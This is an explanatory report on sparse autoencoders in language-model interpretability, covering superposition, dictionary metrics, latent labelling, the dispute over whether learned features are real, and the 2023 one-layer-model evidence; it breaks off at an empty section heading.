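# Sparse autoencoder features in language models: their geometry and the dispute over whether they are real

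## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features have a plain description, such as "text in Arabic script" or "legal terms". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. It became prominent with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They left open whether models really consist of such features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and researchers have argued about it since.

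### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. In Pythia-70M, one of the small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the list has 512 entries, and in the larger Pythia-410M it has 1,024. An activation is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per entry, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

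Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer $\ell$ as a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ stands for the token itself. Each layer's attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Many sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, and others work on the activations inside or just after an MLP.

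Inside an MLP, the network applies a simple nonlinear function separately to each entry of the list, and these entries are usually called neurons. The function makes the individual axes of the space special, so a concept might plausibly line up with one of them. The residual stream has no comparable step. Rotating that whole space, and rotating the weights that read from it to match, would leave the model's computation unchanged, so there is no reason to expect entry 317 to mean anything by itself.

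Most neurons in language models are poor units of explanation because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Knowing only that such a neuron is active isn't enough to tell which kind is present. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also cite a well-known neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

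### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the model, on this view, represents as a unit of its own: the text is in French, or a quotation has just opened. The hypothesis is that each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength $f_i$, plus a constant offset $b$:

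$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

An early hint that models store features as directions came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Working out that a text is in French may take a very nonlinear computation, but the hypothesis is only that the result lies along a line. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. Networks do most of their arithmetic with linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can read a feature stored as a direction in a single step, by taking a dot product. Reading a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers.

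Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented as directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has plenty of support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can push the model's output towards the matching concept. The strong version has several counterexamples, including concepts that seem to lie on curves and surfaces. A sparse autoencoder has the equation above built into it, so it will return directions whether or not the strong version is true.

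The equation doesn't specify how many features there are. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together and a nonlinear function can remove the faint false signals.

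On this account, polysemantic neurons are expected. Each neuron is one axis of the activation space, and because there are more feature directions than axes, each axis overlaps with several of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a flat projection of a high-dimensional code, which mixes several variables.

But a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction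 would therefore favour the neuron that fires for two features. Barez and colleagues accordingly still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows the effect of interference. Three features, A, B and C, are stored in two dimensions. Their directions have length 1 and lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. We read a feature back from an activation by taking the activation's dot product with the feature's direction and applying ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

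| Active features | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the recovery is exact because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When A and B are active and equally strong, each is recovered at half its strength. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write any recovered value of this kind as a signal plus an interference term. Here the signal is 1 and the interference from the other feature is −0.5. If B is less than half as strong as A, B is not recovered at all. If all three features are active and equally strong, they cancel,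 and the activation is the same as for an empty input. So two dimensions can hold three features, but only if the features mostly appear one at a time.

### The autoencoder itself

The triangle example is easy because the directions are given. In a real model, researchers have many activations but no list of features, so they must find the directions and strengths together. This problem has long been known in signal processing as dictionary learning.

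Even if we know the directions, the activation doesn't determine the strengths, because there are two equations and three unknowns. The three directions in the triangle add up to zero, so A at strength 1 gives the same activation as A at 2 with B and C at 1 each, or A at 5 with B and C at 4 each. The intended answer is the one that uses the fewest features, and a sparse autoencoder relies on a preference for such answers.

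It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries should be zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each entry $z_i$ of $z$ belongs to one latent, which is active when $z_i$ is above zero. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its bias, followed by the ReLU, determine when the latent is active. When it is, it adds its decoder direction, the column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary, which normally has far more directions than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues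 at OpenAI went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The sum is a sparsity penalty, called the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that count changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

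The L1 penalty systematically makes latent activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If one latent has exactly the right direction and should be active at strength 1, the loss at strength $c$ is $(1-c)^2 + \lambda c$. This is smallest at $c = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the latent settles at 0.9. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $z_i$ and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length 1.

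The loss contains no term for how the language model uses the activations, so an autoencoder could in principle learn patterns in the text that the model never uses. But because training doesn't take into account a latent's effect on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues could use that effect as an independent check on the latent.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger dictionary learning algorithms before settling on the sparse autoencoder. They needed a method that could handle 8 billion activations. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas the autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

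### Features and latents

Most of the literature uses "feature" both for what the model is supposed to contain and for what the autoencoder learns. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, also uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. Using "feature" in both senses is harmless in a tutorial, but in the dispute over whether features are real it presupposes that they are, because "the autoencoder found 16 million features" sounds like a discovery about the model.

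Some recent papers distinguish features from latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes, and calls the autoencoder's units latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) similarly describes a feature as a concept the model operates on, and a latent as a learned direction that *may* encode one. This report follows that usage, even where the original papers write "feature" for a latent. In the triangle example, we stipulated that A, B and C are features. The latents of an autoencoder trained on activations from that plane might or might not match them.

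### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The design above, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, is the oldest in common use. Later designs are mostly attempts to get rid of shrinkage.

- In a TopK autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues adapted for language models, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same budget to a whole batch of tokens at once, which lets one token use a single latent and another more than 80.
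- JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced, gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero, and penalises the number of active latents by means of an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, borrow one of these rules and add a demand on the dictionary: the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, which pushes the early latents towards general concepts.

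### Measuring a dictionary

Two numbers appear in almost every paper. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that returns the average every time. The two pull against each other, since allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier.

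Neither number shows that the latents are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, by having a separate latent for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table and would explain nothing. The problem also appeared in less extreme cases when *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Matryoshka autoencoders matched those features best despite poor explained variance, while matching pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one after another, had the highest explained variance but matched the features poorly.

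A third measure replaces the true activation with the reconstruction and records how much worse the language model predicts the next token. How good the result looks depends heavily on the scoring scale. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2% for their autoencoder with 16 million latents, on a scale where 0% is the result of wiping out the activation entirely. But wiping it out does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. With the same reconstruction, GPT-4 predicts about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

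To compare directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Any two different directions in the triangle have a cosine similarity of −0.5. For decoder directions of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product.

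The standard comparison for a sparse dictionary is principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method. PCA returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data's variation each accounts for. It can't return more directions than there are dimensions, and it doesn't optimize for sparsity. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version that treats every principal component as a latent. Its reconstruction is perfect, but its L0 is about as large as the number of dimensions. PCA also fails on the triangle. If A, B and C each occur alone and equally often, the data vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane, so the variation doesn't determine which axes to use. Whichever perpendicular pair PCA returns, it can include at most one of the three directions.

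### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label the latents. The simplest way to label one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and read them. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to find a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes.

Researchers can also gather evidence from a latent's effect on the output. They ablate the latent (remove its contribution from the activation) or steer with it (add to that contribution), then check which next tokens become more or less likely. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated the apostrophe latent, the probability of "s" fell the most, as expected if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". Two other latents respond to apostrophes in different settings, such as "I'll" and "don't", so the label "apostrophe" would be too broad for any of the three.

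The reconstruction is never perfect, so swapping it in would change the model's behavior even before any latent is ablated (set to zero). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the usual remedy of computing the reconstruction error on the original input and adding it back. The model then behaves exactly as before until a latent is ablated.

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues used, a model such as GPT-4 is given passages where a latent is active and writes a description. A model then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object",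 to 0.57. The top-scoring latent's description covered several concepts: the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns.

A label that is too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite an example from earlier work of a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it is right whenever the unit is active, and the score drops very little for all the other places where "stop" occurs and the unit is inactive. They expect such errors to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Catching these errors would require GPT-4 to predict a latent's activity on much more text, which they judged extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper method that describes a latent by short patterns of tokens.

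## What it would mean for a feature to be real

Bricken and colleagues left the question open, but one of their conjectures favours the view that features are real. When they enlarged the dictionary, one broad latent often split into several narrower ones, which they called feature splitting. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that training would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. A smaller dictionary would still be a fair summary of that set, because its less specific latents would cover roughly the same features.

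In their conjecture, Bricken and colleagues don't identify what would stop the splitting at the right point. It has to be something other than size, because a dictionary of unlimited size could also turn into the lookup table that Gao and colleagues later warned about. Bricken and colleagues also allow that there may be no right point. If a model represents some concepts as continuous surfaces, there may be no unique way to describe them with a finite list of directions, and larger dictionaries might keep splitting them.

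### Six claims

Someone who says that the features in a dictionary are real may mean any of these things:

- The dictionary is complete: it leaves out no feature that the model represents.
- Its latents are indivisible: none is a combination of simpler features.
- Retraining finds the same latents, even from different random starting weights.
- The latents reflect what the model has learned, and are more than artefacts of the text or of the fitting method.
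- The model uses them, so that its later computation depends on them.
- A single direction is the right shape for each concept, as opposed to a curve, say, or a whole plane.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). Uniqueness is slightly stronger than finding the same latents on retraining, because a biased method could return the same set every time even if other sets were equally good.

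None of the six claims requires that people can understand the latents. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a variable that counts the rounds of a loop inside a program. The variable has a simple role in the computation but matches nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who only reads the passages where it is active would struggle to label it. Smith treats readable meaning and linear representation as independent assumptions, so a network could have either one without the other.

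### How the claims come apart

Leask and colleagues and Smith both discuss a model that represents coloured shapes. Suppose it has one direction for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. A dictionary with six latents, one for each direction, reconstructs this activation exactly with two latents active, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, does so with only one. The L1 penalty is also lower with the nine-latent dictionary, at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for a single latent along the combined direction, compared with 2 for two latents at strength 1.

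Each latent in the dictionary of nine can be split into a color and a shape, and the model has no separate unit for blue squares. The dictionary is still complete, and retraining might produce the same dictionary every time. Its latents would also have clear labels, and steering with "blue square" would work.

A language model might have a single unit for "the" in physics text, or it might represent "the" and "physics" separately. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. If a model represented "the" and "physics" separately, its predictions would have to add up the tokens likely after "the" and the tokens likely in physics. A combined unit can make sharper predictions than that sum. Bricken and colleagues thought that the L1 penalty might be producing some of these combined latents, but that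 the model probably uses combinations to some extent. To tell whether a combination comes from the penalty or from the model, researchers have to look at how later layers read the activation, which the autoencoder's loss does not measure.

It isn't clear what should count as indivisible. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that some latents may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, and others perhaps for goals or probabilities. A proposition is made up of concepts, but a model could still handle it as one unit.

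A set of features can also be complete without being reproducible. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle. Eight evenly spaced directions can reconstruct every position, and so can the same eight directions rotated by ten degrees. The model uses the plane that contains all these directions, but no single direction in the plane is special, so retraining the autoencoder could produce either set.

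In the opposite case, a latent reappears with each retraining but is weak evidence about the model. If much of the text is software licences, licence tokens might form a cluster in the activations of almost any network, and every run would then produce a latent for them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own evidence, since finding the same features in different models shows either that the features aren't products of dictionary learning or that dictionary learning produces them consistently.

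A model can also contain a pattern that it doesn't use. In the blog post *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German studying the brain of someone who doesn't. From the brain's responses to letters, the mind-reader could assemble a pattern that appears whenever the person sees a German verb, even though the person can't recognise German verbs. Something similar happens in real models. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M to study how it chooses between "is" and "are". They found that more latents mark a noun as plural than affect the verb when altered.

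### One correct list

Realists hold that a model has one correct list of features, which better methods would eventually find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) find this assumption in the field's language, such as Bereska and Gavves's "ground truth network features" and Sharkey and colleagues' "carving neural networks at their joints".

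In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer an argument for realism. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit to explain what they could see. They argue that a network that copes with new inputs must have learned regularities from its training data, and that these regularities leave structure inside it. This gives interpretability a fixed target: the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure, which they call the ur-explanation. Even if an explanation produces the same outputs as the network, it is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

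This standard rules out explanations that merely fit a model's outputs. But it gives no reason to prefer six latents over nine in the coloured-shape example, because both dictionaries match the activations exactly. A realist therefore needs a further argument for uniqueness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer separately. They also don't commit to features being directions, so one can consistently be a realist about features and doubt that any sparse autoencoder has found them.

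People hope that features are real partly for practical reasons. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes a proposal by Elhage and colleagues to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With such a list, researchers might be able to check that a model will never lie. A partial list can be useful, but it can't support that guarantee because it may omit a dangerous feature.

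Smith argues that even a full list might not be enough, because a system can know something without representing it explicitly. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit representations, which are identifiable items that stand for something, like cells in a spreadsheet, and tacit knowledge, which exists only in how the whole system behaves. Dennett supports the distinction with a regress argument. If a chess player chooses a move by consulting an inner picture of the board, something still has to choose a move from that picture, so the explanation must eventually end in a process that works without consulting another picture.

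Smith's main example is the chess program AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations before it moves. If it chooses a move because a search 200 moves deep came out better, the reasons for that choice may not be written down anywhere inside it, though Smith notes that the choice itself must appear somewhere. He uses AlphaZero to show that tacit knowledge is possible, but would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

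A dictionary could be complete in the sense that it reconstructs every activation perfectly and still give an incomplete account of the computation, because some of what the model can do lies in the weights that turn one activation into the next. Smith suggests that these computations may come first and that features are sometimes only their by-products. If that were true everywhere, features might be a provisional vocabulary, to be replaced as the science develops better concepts. Goedecke borrows this idea from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs in the same way. Smith doesn't go that far. He thinks there is good evidence for some explicit linear features, and that researchers who want to find examples of worrying behaviour can rely on them. He doubts guarantees that depend on having listed every feature.

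### Real structure at several resolutions

A middle position holds that the structure is real but that no single description of it is the correct one. Bricken and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that dictionaries of different sizes may show the true features "at resolutions of different granularity", but they still assume that true features exist. Williams and colleagues drop that assumption. They point out that in biology, a neuron's firing is a basic step in one mechanism and also has a mechanism of its own, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other. By analogy, a broad latent for mathematical text and the narrower latents that replace it in a larger dictionary could both describe the model correctly, in which case feature splitting would not be a sign of failure.

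Dennett's idea of a real pattern gives this position a test. A pattern is real, roughly, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list and still predicts the data well. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply the idea to grammar in language models by comparing it with belief. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to that belief, but ascribing it to them still predicts what they will say. A grammatical category could be real in this sense even if no single mechanism in the model matches it.

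Williams and colleagues recommend separating the content of a representation (what it stands for) from its vehicle (the internal item that carries the content). Futrell and Mahowald's argument supports claims about content, such as that a model represents plural number, but a latent is a proposed vehicle. The argument therefore helps the middle position less than it may seem to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers have called features: single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits. Plural number could be a real pattern in the model's behaviour whichever of these carries it, or if several carry it together.

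Shortness is at least something that researchers can measure. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) scores a dictionary by the number of bits needed to write down one activation:

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For each active latent, $B$ bits record its strength and $\log_2 D$ bits record which of the $D$ latents it is. At 7 bits per number, the 768 entries of a GPT-2 activation take 5,376 bits. A sparse autoencoder reduces this to 1,405, which means the activations have a pattern to describe.

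A short description under the same formula can show that a dictionary captures structure, but it doesn't identify the model's own units. For the coloured shapes, the formula gives $2 \times (7 + \log_2 6) \approx 19$ bits with six latents and $7 + \log_2 9 \approx 10$ bits with nine, so the description is shorter with the combinations, which the model doesn't have. A lookup table with a separate latent for each of 8 billion activations would need only about 40 bits per token. To exclude it, we have to count the bits needed to write down the dictionary too, and which dictionary gives the shortest total then depends on how much text we want to describe.

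### Choosing a dictionary for its usefulness

Instrumentalists ask which dictionary works best for a given purpose instead of searching for the correct list of features. Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries miss information and that many latents in large ones can be broken into simpler pieces, so they recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Paulo and Belrose, who found that many latents change with the random seed, call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the space of activations. Williams and colleagues also want to judge decompositions by how well they support prediction and intervention, so the middle position is not sharply separate from instrumentalism.

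The general case for instrumentalism is that several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of it. The first is underspecification, where the data don't determine the explanation, as with the two sets of directions around the circle. Researchers can reduce this by restricting which explanations they allow. The second is overdetermination, where the model has several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Removing one may then change nothing even if the model was using it, so researchers need more targeted interventions to tell whether it was. The paper proposes that researchers always state an explanation's task, meaning the questions it has to answer, the forms it may take, and how its errors are measured.

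A realist can reply that usefulness needs explaining. If a latent corresponds to nothing in the model, it would be strange for steering with it to change the output as its label predicts. In the coloured shapes example, steering with "blue square" works because its direction is the sum of two directions that the model uses. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a latent overlaps with something the model uses, but the latent could still be a compound, or a fragment of something larger.

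The positions lead to different expectations. If there is one correct list of features, dictionaries should become more alike as they grow and as training improves. Smith suggests that the measurements might change visibly once a dictionary is wide enough, though in 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. On the middle view, dictionaries may differ, but the latents of one should divide or merge predictably into those of another. Instrumentalists would expect the best dictionary to change with the task, and can accept two dictionaries that have little in common if both work well for their tasks.

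## The first case for real features, from a one-layer model in 2023

The dispute started with a one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Its MLP has only 512 neurons, and they expected a model this small to have fewer features than a large one, so a modest dictionary might cover them. A latent's effects are also easy to calculate. The model's only MLP sits just before the output, so each latent raises or lowers the scores of the possible next tokens almost in proportion to its activation.

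A one-layer model uses its MLP's output in a nearly linear way, so it may be more likely to store features as directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may therefore be less likely to hold in deeper models.

The researchers recorded the MLP's activations on 40 million passages and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on them. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they were never active in a large sample of text, and another 292 were active less than once in a million examples. The researchers suspected that the very rare latents were an artefact of training. They excluded both groups, leaving 3,636 latents.

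*Towards Monosemanticity* found no single metric that identified the best dictionary. It first tried choosing the one that gave the shortest total description of the data, but that length didn't track how interpretable or sparse the latents were. It instead relied on reading many latents by hand and measuring how often each was active and how large the reconstruction error was.

### The Arabic-script latent

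Bricken and colleagues examined four latents in detail, one each for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). They tested whether each latent is active only in the right context, is active throughout that context, and has a fitting effect on the output. They also checked whether a single neuron does the same job and whether a similar latent appears in a second model.

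To judge the Arabic latent, they needed a definition of Arabic text that didn't depend on the latent. They used a proxy, a score for how much likelier a string $s$ is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

This is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard character code. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. The label therefore fits the strong activations, which also affect the output most, but only poorly fits the weak ones.

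Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. Some of its misses follow a pattern. It is inactive on the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), where a different Arabic latent is active. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into pieces, the latent responds only to the last piece, and yet another latent responds to the first. So this dictionary splits Arabic script among several latents, and the test can't show whether the model splits it the same way.

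The latent's effect on the model's output, which plays no part in the autoencoder's training, matters most for the dispute. If the latent only reflected patterns in the text, we wouldn't expect it to push the model's predictions in the right direction. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights and found that the latent has little effect on most tokens but clearly raises the scores of a small group, which seem to be Arabic characters and pieces of them. When they ablated the latent on real Arabic text, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. They also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the continuation fitted the Arabic label. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is indivisible, since steering with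 a combined direction such as "blue square" would work too.

Someone who studied the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic latent. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 passages that activate each neuron most strongly, and only one neuron had any Arabic in its 20, in a single passage. The neuron whose activity most resembles the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude, rather than copying a single one.

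For the last test, they trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and trained a matching dictionary on it. The latent in the second dictionary whose activity best matched the Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91 with it, and also responds to Arabic script. The other three latents gave similar results on this test but varied more in how well they matched their proxies:

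| Latent | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its best match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A low figure in the middle column can reflect a flaw in the proxy rather than in the latent. The base64 proxy also matches hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. The DNA proxy excludes sequences with spaces in them, such as "TGG AGT", on which the DNA latent is correctly active.

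Bricken and colleagues say that they hand-picked these four latents. Scripts and DNA have simple definitions that a computer can check, but there is no such definition for text about fantasy games, the subject of another latent. The four case studies therefore show that such latents exist, but not how common they are.

### Are typical latents readable?

To assess the rest, one of the authors scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He gave each up to 14 points, with higher scores for a confident, specific label that fitted both the text and the effect on the output. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even guess at a label for a typical neuron. He judged examples from the whole range of activity, because a neuron's strongest examples can fit a single label even when its weaker ones don't. The gap is large, but it comes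 from one scorer and only 162 latents and neurons.

For a bigger sample, Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude label latents and neurons, then predict their activity from the labels. Its predictions were much more accurate for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the labels to judge which next tokens each latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

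The activity scores depend heavily on the choice of passages. Many of the test passages came from places where the latent was active, but a typical latent is inactive almost everywhere in ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the passages to match real frequencies, many latents' scores fell close to zero, because even a few wrong predictions of activity then outweighed everything the label got right. The neurons' scores changed less. Latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights also had a higher median activity score than those from the original model, so a good score is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

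The human scores were lower for weak activations than for strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest one explanation that bears on whether the latents are real. If a latent's direction were at a slight angle to the feature's true direction, the latent would respond correctly to strong examples and erratically to weak ones.

### The same latents in two models

The paper's strongest evidence for realism comes from comparing the two transformers. For each latent in the first model's dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found the latent in the second model's dictionary whose activity correlated most closely with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search among neurons. They took this as a sign that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

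Part of the gap may come from the method, because each latent had thousands of possible matches while each neuron had only 512, and a larger pool makes a good match more likely. Several latents in the first dictionary could also have the same best match in the second, so a high median doesn't mean that the latents correspond one to one. Half of the latents had a best match below 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that in these cases the two dictionaries may divide the same broad feature differently, or the two models may have learned different features.

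Two latents can be active in the same places but affect the model's output differently. The activations of the two Arabic latents have a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on next-token scores have a correlation of only 0.23. The gap is larger for a pair that responds to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between their effects is negative.

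Bricken and colleagues attribute the mismatch to interference. Both PLOS latents strongly raise the score of the full stop that comes next, but they also change the scores of thousands of other tokens slightly and more or less at random. These small changes dominate the correlation. To remove their influence, the researchers multiplied each latent's activity by its effect on the token that actually came next in the text. By this measure, latents that were active in the same places generally helped to predict the same tokens.

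These results show that the latents don't depend on the starting weights of one particular model. But both models had the same design and training text, and Bricken and colleagues call this the "most minimal version of universality". They found some further support in earlier reports of neurons or directions for base64, French and text in capitals in other models. As with the software licences, though, the overlap could come from the training text.

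A replication by Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, shows why recurrence isn't enough. He trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and also found that many latents were readable. But more than half of his latents were very rarely active, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction. The same direction appeared when he trained autoencoders with other random seeds. He took this as a sign that it came from the model rather than the autoencoder, but he couldn't work out what it represented.

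### How much of the layer the latents cover

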